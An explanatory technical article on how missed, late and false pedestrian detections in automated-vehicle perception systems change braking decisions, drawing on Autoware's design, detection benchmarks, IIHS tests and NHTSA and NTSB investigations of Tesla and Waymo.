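# How missed, late and false pedestrian detections change the decisions of automated vehicles

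## How a driving system gets from sensor data to a braking decision

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. One part of the system, *perception*, turns raw sensor measurements into an estimate of the street, in the form of a list or map of surrounding objects with their position, speed and type. Another part, the *planner*, uses this estimate to choose the vehicle's path and speed. If a pedestrian is missing from the estimate, enters it late or appears in it as something else, the vehicle may brake late or not at all. The vehicle may also brake unnecessarily if the estimate includes a pedestrian who does not exist.

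### From raw measurements to a list of objects

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey of perception software, divides the usual driving system into sensing, perception, planning and control. It splits the perception of surrounding objects into detection, tracking and prediction. Autoware, an open-source driving system, follows this pattern, and its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0 in enough detail to trace how it processes data about one pedestrian.

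Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead, in plain view. A camera records her as a patch of pixels but does not measure her distance directly. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, recording a scatter of points where the pulses struck her. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures her speed along the line of sight, but it gives a coarser outline. Autoware's default set-up detects objects with lidar alone, and other configurations add camera and radar detectors.

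Two detectors run by default on the lidar points. The simpler one removes ground points and groups the rest into clusters. The main one, a neural network called CenterPoint, divides the space around the vehicle into cells 0.32 metres wide, so an adult half a metre across covers about two of them. It gives each detected object a position, a size, a type and a *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1 that ranks detections by how strongly the data support them. Autoware's base model has a cut-off of 0.35, so a pedestrian who scores 0.34 is missing from CenterPoint's output even if she is close to the vehicle.

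With a lower cut-off, the system would keep more detections of real people, but also more false detections caused by signposts and reflections. A camera-only detector in the same system has a cut-off of 0.2. Autoware's developers have planned a stricter threshold for such detectors to limit false reports, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one. They also offer an optional second lidar network with cells half as wide, meant especially for pedestrians and cyclists near the vehicle.

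A *missed detection*, or false negative, is a real object that the perception system does not report. A *false detection*, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there or is not an obstacle. Both terms apply to the output of the whole perception system. If CenterPoint rejects a pedestrian but the clustering detector finds her, this is not a missed detection, although the system may describe her less well.

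### Tracks, labels and predicted paths

A single detection gives an object's position and shape. Estimating a pedestrian's speed takes at least two detections, and software has to establish that both belong to the same person. The record that links detections of one object over time is called a *track*. The *Object* data format in ROS, a widely used set of robotics software, reflects this distinction. Programs that receive this data can rely on a valid position and shape for a detected object, but on a valid speed and acceleration only for a tracked one. Autoware's tracker extrapolates each existing track to the present, matches new detections to it, deletes stale tracks and starts new ones. By default, it publishes the result ten times a second.

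Trackers usually treat a new track as provisional before confirming it. In MathWorks' *multiobjecttracker system object*, a tracker for engineering simulations, a new track is "tentative" until it has collected enough detections, though the tracker can confirm it at once if the object's type is already known. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* also withholds tentative tracks by default, and an older version of Autoware required three measurements before a pedestrian track counted as confident. This helps prevent a false detection that lasts one frame from triggering the brakes, but it also delays the response to a real pedestrian. At ten frames a second, the third measurement arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time. Once the track exists, the tracker can keep predicting the pedestrian's position through a frame or two in which a detector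 loses her.

The object also has a type. ROS's *ObjectClassification* format provides twelve labels, each with a probability. They include car, bicycle, pedestrian and unknown, as well as two for things a vehicle can safely drive over or under, such as a leaf or an overpass. By default, Autoware estimates the speed of unknown objects but leaves it out of the output, so if the system fails to classify a pedestrian, the next stage may not receive her speed.

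The system then predicts where each tracked object will go. Autoware's standard method derives likely paths from the lanes on a detailed map, and its launch software does not start prediction without that map.

### What the planner receives, and when the brakes act

By this point, the system represents the pedestrian as a short record. In Autoware, the record for each recognised object contains an identifier, a probability that the object exists, a type with its confidence, position and orientation, speed, acceleration, predicted paths and a shape. It has no field for where the pedestrian is looking, and the list of objects leaves out candidates that fell below the cut-off. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a more integrated design, criticises modular systems for passing on such limited information and for letting errors accumulate from stage to stage.

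Some designs can also give the planner information about obstacles that the detectors miss. Autoware, for example, sends it the obstacle points, without object labels or speeds, and a grid map that marks blind spots from which something could emerge. A person whom every detector misses may still appear in this data as a few unlabeled points, and the planner's rules determine whether the vehicle brakes for them.

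The planner compares the predicted paths with the vehicle's own and produces a trajectory. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the control layer as converting that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A separate emergency function may run in parallel with its own threshold. This threshold is often based on *time to collision*, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed.

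The system may also fail to brake for a pedestrian because of that threshold. The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) acts only if the danger persists over several consecutive scans. In simulated crossings, it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 collisions that timely braking could have prevented (about 76 per cent) and in 799 of 71,497 trials that needed no braking (about 1 per cent). Those misses are tolerated because the main driving system is expected to respond to anyone who has been visible for a while. If the emergency brake does not act, that does not prove that the perception system missed the pedestrian.

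*Response delay* is the time between when an object becomes visible and when the brakes take effect. It includes the wait for the next sensor frame, any frames in which the detection score is still too low, the time the tracker takes to confirm the track, the planner's computing time and the time the brakes take to build up force.

The system described so far is modular, meaning that people design what each stage passes to the next. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control command as one task, and training adjusts its internal stages to improve the driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term no longer implies a single undivided network, since many such systems still produce object lists, maps or occupancy estimates internally but learn them jointly with planning. An advantage is that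 information a fixed record would discard, such as posture, can in principle still influence braking. Stratil and colleagues see a drawback in that these systems are harder to explain and validate, because one without explicit perception outputs gives an investigator no object list to check for a missed pedestrian.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

Quite different events inside a driving system can cause the same visible failure, whether the car stops too late, fails to stop or stops for no apparent reason.

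| Situation | What perception reports | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| A person is fully hidden, for instance behind a parked van | Nothing, since no sensor has a line of sight | Late braking once the person emerges |
| A person is visible but undetected | Nothing, or nothing until late | No braking, or late braking |
| A person is detected but misread | An object with the wrong type, speed or path | The wrong manoeuvre, such as too little braking |
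| An object is reported that is not there | An obstacle with no real counterpart | Phantom braking or needless slowness |

*Late braking* here means braking that starts too late to avoid a collision comfortably, or at all. *Phantom braking* is braking when there is no real obstacle or conflict. *Occlusion* occurs when something blocks a sensor's view. It may be partial, so the distinction between a hidden person and an undetected one is less sharp than it appears in the table.

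A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows why investigators need data from inside the vehicle to tell a late detection from a pedestrian who was hidden until late. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near a school, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator: the girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. Waymo said the taxi braked from 17 to 6 mph before contact, as Thubron reported in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. Street-camera footage could have looked much the same if the child had been in plain view and the taxi had failed to recognise her for a second. An investigator therefore needs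 to know when she came into the sensors' view and when the perception system first detected her. If those times are close together, the investigator can turn from the detector to the speed at which the car approached the queue.

Misreading an object means getting its type, speed or path wrong. The best-known example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Losing track of an object can cause similar harm even when the system gets its type right. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which an attack made the vehicle ahead disappear from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, started braking 0.6 seconds late on average and crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs.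 That crash rate does not carry over to pedestrians, because the simulations tested attacks on the detection of vehicles, but the same failure could occur with a pedestrian in any controller that discards an object's history when the track breaks.

False detections can cause unexpected braking, which led US regulators to investigate Tesla cars in 2022, and can also contribute to crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information passed from perception to control while simulated vehicles crossed an intersection without traffic lights. Across 18,356 runs, phantom objects, missed objects and delayed information all raised the odds of a collision. The cross traffic consisted of vehicles rather than pedestrians, and results from one intersection don't establish a general ranking of the errors.

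### Errors that change nothing

Many perception errors do not affect braking. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, treats an error as relevant to planning only if it can alter information the planner uses, such as whether an obstacle exists or where it is. In a system that combines camera and lidar, a miss by one sensor may have no effect if the other detects the pedestrian. The system can also recover from a miss if the tracker maintains the pedestrian's track through a one-frame gap, or if the detector finds her while she is still far away.

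The effect of an error also depends on where the object is and how long the error lasts. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates how hard a vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error in a recorded street scene. Two of the missed objects were on the opposite road, one of them more than ten metres to the side, and they looked dangerous only because the calculation ignored lanes. A false object in the same scene called for mild braking in any single frame, 1.46 metres per second squared, but persisted for 24 frames. It received the highest score because the disturbance accumulated, an effect that counting errors or grading them frame by frame would miss.

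### Who can correct the error

Depending on the kind of system, a human driver may still be able to correct an error that gets through these stages. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. The driver is driving the whole time, so an attentive driver can still stop if AEB misses a pedestrian. However, a false activation has already slowed the car by the time the driver reacts.

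Supervised driver assistance, Level 2 on the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), steers and controls speed continuously. The driver remains responsible and is expected to correct perception errors, a role that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarises as "You Drive, You Monitor". The NTSB's crash investigations give reason to doubt that drivers will always do this. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* lists considerable limits in hazard detection at this level, as well as drivers who disengage from the task for long periods. Even an alert driver needs time to notice that the car is not slowing, which leaves less distance for braking.

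At Levels 3 to 5, the system does the whole driving task while engaged, including avoiding collisions. A Level 3 driver must take over on request, but a system that has not detected a pedestrian will not issue a request because of that pedestrian. Remote help for driverless taxis has a similar limit. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles. Waymo says they do not watch the vehicles continuously but answer questions the vehicles send, and a vehicle can reject their advice. This may help with a blocked street, but not in the second or two after a child steps out.

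Remote staff can also make errors. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent answered no, and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB findings reported by Land Line. Operators told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office questioned this in light of an NTSB investigation into a Waymo vehicle.

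## Why a pedestrian is not detected

Suppose the pedestrian 40 metres ahead now stands behind a parked car, with only her head and shoulders visible to the sensors. The perception system could in principle still detect her from this small amount of data, but several errors can keep her off the planner's list of objects, and they tend to accumulate. Perception systems also miss people in full view, mostly in poor light.

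### From partial cover to a missing pedestrian

Sensors collect less data on a pedestrian who is partly hidden. If a lidar's pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring pulses at 40 metres are about 14 centimetres apart horizontally and 28 centimetres apart vertically, so an adult in full view returns roughly 20 points. If a car hides all but the top 40 centimetres of her, only one or two rows of pulses reach her, and she returns about five points. The other pulses hit the car, and a detector that groups nearby points into clusters may count those five as part of it. The camera image shows only a small patch of her, without legs or hips.

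The missing parts matter because a neural network learns what a pedestrian looks like from labelled examples. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined detectors trained on CityPersons, a collection of street images from European cities, and found that hiding any body joint significantly raised the miss rate. A typical case was a person behind a low, wide obstacle such as a vehicle, with only the head and upper body in view. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, and people in side view more often than people facing towards or away from the camera. Both findings matter for automated vehicles because someone waiting at the kerb often stands with legs together, and someone crossing a car's path is usually side-on to it.

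In a crowd, people can block the camera's view of one another. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then delete any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one, a step known as non-maximum suppression. When two people overlap in the image, this step can delete the box around the person behind as if it were a duplicate. The network may also merge the two people before this step. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which proposes a detector for crowds, shows a baseline network responding to neighbouring pedestrians with one diffuse blob, and responding weakly or not at all to some people behind obstacles. These images are selected examples, so they do not measure how common the failure is. The planner can still brake for a merged pair, but the danger is greater if the person behind walks out of the group, because the system has no separate record of her.

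A weak response from the network also produces a low confidence score. A pedestrian might score 0.6 in plain view but 0.3 behind the car. The lower score is below the cut-off for Autoware's lidar detector, so the detector leaves her out of its output even though the network responded to her.

A detection that scores just above the cut-off may not be repeated in enough frames to start a track. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row, and the detector finds the person in each frame with probability p. The average wait for the third consecutive detection is then (1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)) frames, which is 3.2 frames when p is 0.97 and 5.8 when p is 0.73. This formula is too optimistic because it assumes that frames are independent. A car that hides part of a person in one frame usually hides the same part in the next, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. As a result,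 the tracker will start a track for some people almost at once and for others only when they step out from behind the car.

### How often detectors miss partly hidden people

The two probabilities in that example correspond to miss rates that Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) measured in *Occlusion for Free*. They trained YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector from 2023, on KITTI, a set of driving scenes recorded in Germany. The detector missed 3 per cent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 per cent of largely occluded ones. The test images contained 709 labelled pedestrians. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the labelled box by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

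KITTI's annotators labelled each pedestrian as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown, but the dataset does not define "largely occluded" as a percentage. Distance may also explain some of the gap, because the occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and the visible ones 13.2 metres. When the detector found a largely occluded person, 15 per cent of its boxes were more than a tenth too short, compared with 1 per cent for visible people. Most of those short boxes had low confidence.

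CityPersons defines occlusion as "heavy" when less than 65 per cent of the person is visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) collects CityPersons results for detectors published between 2018 and 2021. Their log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of stricter and more lenient cut-offs, was 5.8 to 7.3 per cent for people at least 90 per cent visible and 46.6 to 53.3 per cent for the heavy group. These figures are dated, and they are not directly comparable with the KITTI ones because the metric, the images and the meaning of "heavy" all differ. In both benchmarks, however, heavy occlusion multiplied the miss rate by about seven to nine.

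The score researchers usually report on CityPersons does not reflect this gap because it covers only the "reasonable" subset, which contains people who are at least 65 per cent visible and at least 50 pixels tall. The detectors in the same collection scored between 8.8 and 11.0 per cent on this subset, but they missed about half of the heavily occluded people.

Both benchmarks score single images from one camera. A vehicle gets many frames and often has other sensors, so a 27 per cent miss rate does not mean that it would miss 27 per cent of such people before reaching them. But real streets can be harder than the benchmark. When Onyenweaku and colleagues ran a KITTI-trained detector on 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria, its accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on the same images. The data sets differ in too many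 ways to isolate the reason, but a miss rate measured in one city is a poor guide to the miss rate in another.

KITTI's occlusion categories do not separate children from adults, so these results cannot establish whether detectors miss children more often. Children's smaller size is a reason to expect that they do. A 1.2-metre child at 20 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres, and a parked car that leaves an adult's head and shoulders in view can hide a child completely. CityPersons' 50-pixel minimum also excludes children from the score at distances where adults still count. These effects of size do not show whether detectors are worse at recognising children than adults when both are equally visible and equally large in the image.

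### Confidence on the way to an obstacle

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, plots when detectors become confident during an approach, which a miss rate does not show. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph through 972 combinations of weather and cover, and five general-purpose camera detectors scored each view. The researchers checked whether the average of the five scores reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the distance it needs to stop comfortably on a dry road.

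With a clear view, the average passed 0.75 well before that point. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign in good weather, the average was close to zero at 25.55 metres and exceeded 0.75 only once the car was less than 13.55 metres away. The team also drove a real vehicle, under human control, towards a sign with a person standing in front of it.

| Scene | Stopping distance | Average score there | Where the score passes 0.75 |
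|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: ambulance, clear weather | 25.55 m | About 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Simulation: ambulance, rain at night | 25.55 m | Negligible | About 12.55 m |
| Simulation: ambulance, rain by day | 25.55 m | About 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Simulation: ambulance, cloud, rain, fog and darkness | 25.55 m | Negligible | 11 to 12 m |
| Real road at 25 mph, person in front of sign | 19 m | About 0 | Just before 13 m |
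| Real road at 10 mph, person in front of sign | 6 m | High | 28 m, lost near 10 m, regained at 7 m |

In these examples, the ambulance caused most of the drop in performance, and bad weather added only another metre or two. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate poor performance, and a large share of the simulated approaches caused no problems.

The scores did not always rise steadily, either. In the rainy night scene, the average climbed to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then recovered. In the real run at 10 mph, it dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at a distance of ten metres, after staying high for about 16 metres of travel. A planner that acted on each frame separately might start braking and then stop, which is one reason to use a tracker that can bridge a short gap in detection. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign. Running several camera networks side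 by side is therefore a weak safeguard when they all receive the same obstructed image.

The general pattern should carry over to pedestrians, but the distances should not. Partial cover lowers the score, which recovers as the object grows in the image and more of it comes into view, and this can happen too late for the vehicle to brake comfortably. A stop sign is flat and rigid, with a fixed shape and colour, while a pedestrian changes pose and may walk further behind the ambulance or out from it. The 0.75 threshold is also far stricter than the cut-offs in Autoware. Vassilev and colleagues counted any individual score below 0.20 as zero, so if one of the five detectors missed the sign, the other four had to average 0.94 to meet the threshold. They chose it for this experiment, not as a general safety standard. The test also did not include lidar, radar or a tracker. A vehicle's map may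 show the location of a stop sign but cannot show where a pedestrian is.

### Missed in plain view: darkness and reflective clothing

At night, a system can miss a pedestrian even when nothing blocks its view of her. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* notes that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

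In January 2025 IIHS published a test of whether reflective clothing helps cars detect pedestrians, using the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed its path at a right angle. According to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people in* (2025), the dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips placed as on a road worker's clothes. The researchers ran the test with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crossing, and with the federally recommended 20 lux.

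Zino (2025) reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 per cent. Both cars did worst when the dummy wore reflective strips, hitting it every time, under all three lighting levels, without slowing. The CR-V also hit the dummy every time it wore the reflective jacket. The Forester hit the dummy only once, when it was wearing reflective clothing.

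A possible explanation is that reflective strips send the headlights' light straight back, so the camera sees a few bright bars with little of the human outline around them. The test cannot confirm this, because IIHS measured whether the cars slowed, not what their perception software reported. The Forester's record shows that at least one car of that year could do the task.

The result also shows a gap in ordinary safety ratings. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the child and adult dummies in the standard IIHS test both wear black shirts and blue trousers. With the dummies dressed this way, the CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-best rating, in the night-time evaluation, and the Forester had earned "superior". IIHS had not evaluated the CX-5 at night. A good score with one outfit evidently did not carry over to the outfit that caused the most trouble, which people who work beside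 traffic wear to be safe.

### Glare, fog and the investigation of Tesla

Bright light can hide a pedestrian from a camera as completely as darkness can. Sun glare washes out part of the image, and fog or dust lowers the contrast of the whole image. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, performs in such conditions. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021.

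NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. The Arizona police said the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November (NHTSA gives the date as the 28th) and attributed it to the sun in the Tesla driver's eyes, according to ABC17 News.

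The driver is supposed to catch what the cameras miss, but low sun can dazzle both at once. Tesla's answer is a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. The investigation is mainly about whether it does so in time.

By March 2026, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began updating the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might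 have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting.

The Arizona case is good evidence that a camera-based system can keep driving when its view is poor, but weaker evidence about the exact error that preceded the woman's death. The evidence does not establish that FSD failed to detect her. NHTSA has published no frame-by-frame account of the software's output about her, and the alleged defect concerns the warning to the driver, not pedestrian detection.

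On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It now estimates the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and is examining six more incidents. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July with answers due by 12 August, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and whether changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility had led to more missed detections. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. After a further crash on 13 October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) listed the engineering analysis among the open questions about Tesla's cameras.

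### What extra sensors can repair

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so neither needs daylight or street lamps, and radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Either could give the planner evidence of an obstacle when low sun has washed out the camera image. One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The title alone does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

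Lidar and radar also have weaknesses. Raindrops scatter lidar pulses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that heavy rain can keep a lidar from detecting objects. Radar may detect something ahead without identifying it as a person. The software also needs a rule for handling disagreements between sensors. If it reports only objects that the camera confirms, radar adds little when the camera fails.

Better software for the same camera has so far improved detection only modestly. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained detectors on images with parts of the pedestrians masked out. This raised accuracy on KITTI's hard cases by 0.041 on the same 0-to-1 scale but did not help on CityPersons. Adding a depth map made the detector less accurate. Another network had estimated the map from the same image, so it contained no new sensor data.

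They had more success flagging detections as occluded. Their method estimates a person's distance twice, from her height in the image and from the nearest surface inside her bounding box. If a parked car covers part of her, the second estimate gives the distance to the car. For one pedestrian the two estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 metres. Given one heavily occluded and one fully visible person, the method ranked them correctly about 91 per cent of the time. A planner could use the flag to allow for more uncertainty about the person's position. But the method needs a bounding box, so it can't help with people the detector misses altogether.

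More sensors on a car help very little when a person is completely hidden. The metal side of a parked van blocks visible light, laser pulses and radar waves, so a vehicle with a camera, lidar and radar has no more direct evidence of someone behind the van than a vehicle with one camera. Mounting a sensor higher or further forward shifts the edge of the hidden area, which may bring the person into view a moment sooner.

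## How late detection becomes late braking

A car that would have hit a pedestrian may stop in time if a sensor detects her slightly sooner or the system responds slightly faster. In a simple case, the outcome depends only on the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian when she first becomes visible, the response delay and how hard the car brakes.

### From delay to impact speed

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when a pedestrian comes into view at distance d and stays in its path. During the response delay t, the car keeps its speed and covers a distance of vt, which leaves d − vt for braking. With a constant deceleration a, the square of the car's speed falls by 2a for every metre it travels, so

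impact speed² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the car stops before it reaches her. If vt is greater than d, the car hits her at full speed before the brakes act.

Suppose a pedestrian becomes visible 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). If the car decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 12.1 metres to stop once the brakes act.

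| Response delay | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 20.8 m | Stops with about 9 m to spare |
| 0.93 s | 12.1 m | Only just stops |
| 1.0 s | 11.1 m | Impact at about 14 km/h |
| 1.2 s | 8.3 m | Impact at about 28 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 4.2 m | Impact at about 40 km/h |
| 1.8 s | None | Impact at 50 km/h |

With delays of up to 0.93 seconds, the car still stops in time, but with less room to spare as the delay grows. The next tenth of a second raises the impact speed from zero to 17 km/h, while increasing the delay from 1.5 to 1.6 seconds adds only about 3 km/h. This is because a braking car loses much of its speed near the end of its braking distance. Its speed halves only after it has covered three quarters of that distance, and the car in this example is still travelling at 14 km/h one metre before its stopping point.

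Engineers often express the same problem as *required deceleration*, the constant rate of braking that would just avoid a collision from the current distance and speed. It is 3.9 metres per second squared when the pedestrian appears, 4.6 after 0.3 seconds and 8.7 after one second. The car can manage only 8, so by then braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. On a wet road that allows only 5, required deceleration reaches the limit after 0.41 seconds.

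An investigator cannot tell from the impact speed whether the pedestrian appeared late or the system responded late. At 50 km/h and with the same braking, a car that detects a pedestrian at 25 metres and takes 1.0 seconds to respond hits her at the same speed as one that detects her at 15.3 metres and takes 0.3 seconds. If the investigator knows only the initial speed v, the braking and the impact speed, he or she can work out the distance left when braking began, d − vt, but not the detection distance d and the response time t separately.

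The formula also leaves out steering and the pedestrian's movement. Braking can prevent a collision even when the car can't stop in time, because delaying the car by a few tenths of a second may let a crossing pedestrian get out of its path.

### What the extra speed does to a pedestrian

The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. In the example, the car that responds after 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian with about eight times the energy of the car that responds after 1.0 seconds.

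Injury risk also rises steeply with impact speed. Brian Tefft estimated a widely used risk curve for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011). In his estimate, the average risk of severe injury was 10 per cent at 16 mph (26 km/h), 25 per cent at 23 mph (37 km/h) and 50 per cent at 31 mph (50 km/h). The risk of death was 10 per cent at 23 mph and 50 per cent at 42 mph (68 km/h).

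In the example, a delay of 1.2 seconds gives a risk of severe injury slightly above 10 per cent on this curve. A further 0.6 seconds of delay, for a total of 1.8 seconds, raises the risk to about 50 per cent.

The curve is a rough guide for today's streets. Tefft used US crashes from 1994 to 1998 and included only pedestrians aged 15 or over, so it does not give the risk for a child. IIHS reported in 2024 that injury risk climbs faster with speed when a vehicle has a taller front end, so the curve probably understates the danger from a modern SUV or pickup.

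### Where the delay comes from

The response delay starts with the sensor cycle. If a sensor delivers ten frames a second, a pedestrian who steps out just after one frame isn't recorded until the next, almost 0.1 seconds later. The average delay is 0.05 seconds. The computer then needs time to detect her, predict her path and plan a response. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sets a target of 0.1 seconds for the processing from sensor data to driving decision, but actual computing times vary with the software and hardware.

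Confirming a track can take longer than the computing. In the older version of Autoware described earlier, it took at least 0.2 seconds.

The brakes also take time to build up force. UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers passenger-car brakes in many countries, allows up to 0.6 seconds from the start of brake actuation until the brakes reach the required force. Modern electrically assisted brakes can be much faster. If the force rises evenly, the build-up has nearly the same effect as a delay of half its length followed by full braking, so a build-up of 0.6 seconds counts as about 0.3 seconds of delay in the formula.

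An average wait of 0.05 seconds for the first frame, plus 0.2 for confirmation, 0.1 for computing and 0.1 for the brakes, gives a total delay of 0.45 seconds. With that delay, the car in the example would stop with almost seven metres to spare. The values come from separate sources, and the total does not describe any particular vehicle. It also excludes any delay built into the planner to gather more evidence before braking hard.

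Missed frames can use up that margin. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row, as in the earlier example of a partly hidden pedestrian. If the other parts of the delay add up to 0.25 seconds, the third detection in a row has to arrive by the seventh frame for the car to stop in time. The tracker misses that deadline in about 0.3 per cent of cases when the detection probability is 0.97 per frame, and in about 23 per cent when it is 0.73.

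Like the average waits in the earlier example, these percentages assume that detection in each frame is independent of the others. They also assume a constant detection probability, although detection usually gets easier as the car approaches, and a second sensor may detect the pedestrian sooner. The example still shows why a moderate drop in detection per frame can greatly increase the chance of braking too late.

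### The Santa Monica collision

In the Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026, a child came into view only a short distance ahead of a driverless taxi. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a set of preliminary findings released on 3 March, is the most detailed official account so far. It draws on video from the taxi and a school surveillance camera.

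At about 8:30 a.m., a Jaguar I-Pace running Waymo's fifth-generation driving system had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. With nobody inside, it turned left from Pearl Street onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the last vehicle in the queue, on the side away from the approaching taxi. She moved towards the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The taxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries that did not require transport to hospital. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the taxi to the kerb.

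Earlier accounts described the scene differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Santa Monica police said she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

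She came from the taxi's left and it struck her near its right headlight, which suggests that she had almost cleared its path. If the taxi had arrived slightly later, she might have got past it even without a full stop.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the girl "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph and the braking but give no impact speed, so the lower figure comes only from Waymo. Neither source gives the distance at which she became visible or the time before the brakes took effect. "Immediately detected" could refer to the first detection, a confirmed track or the decision to brake.

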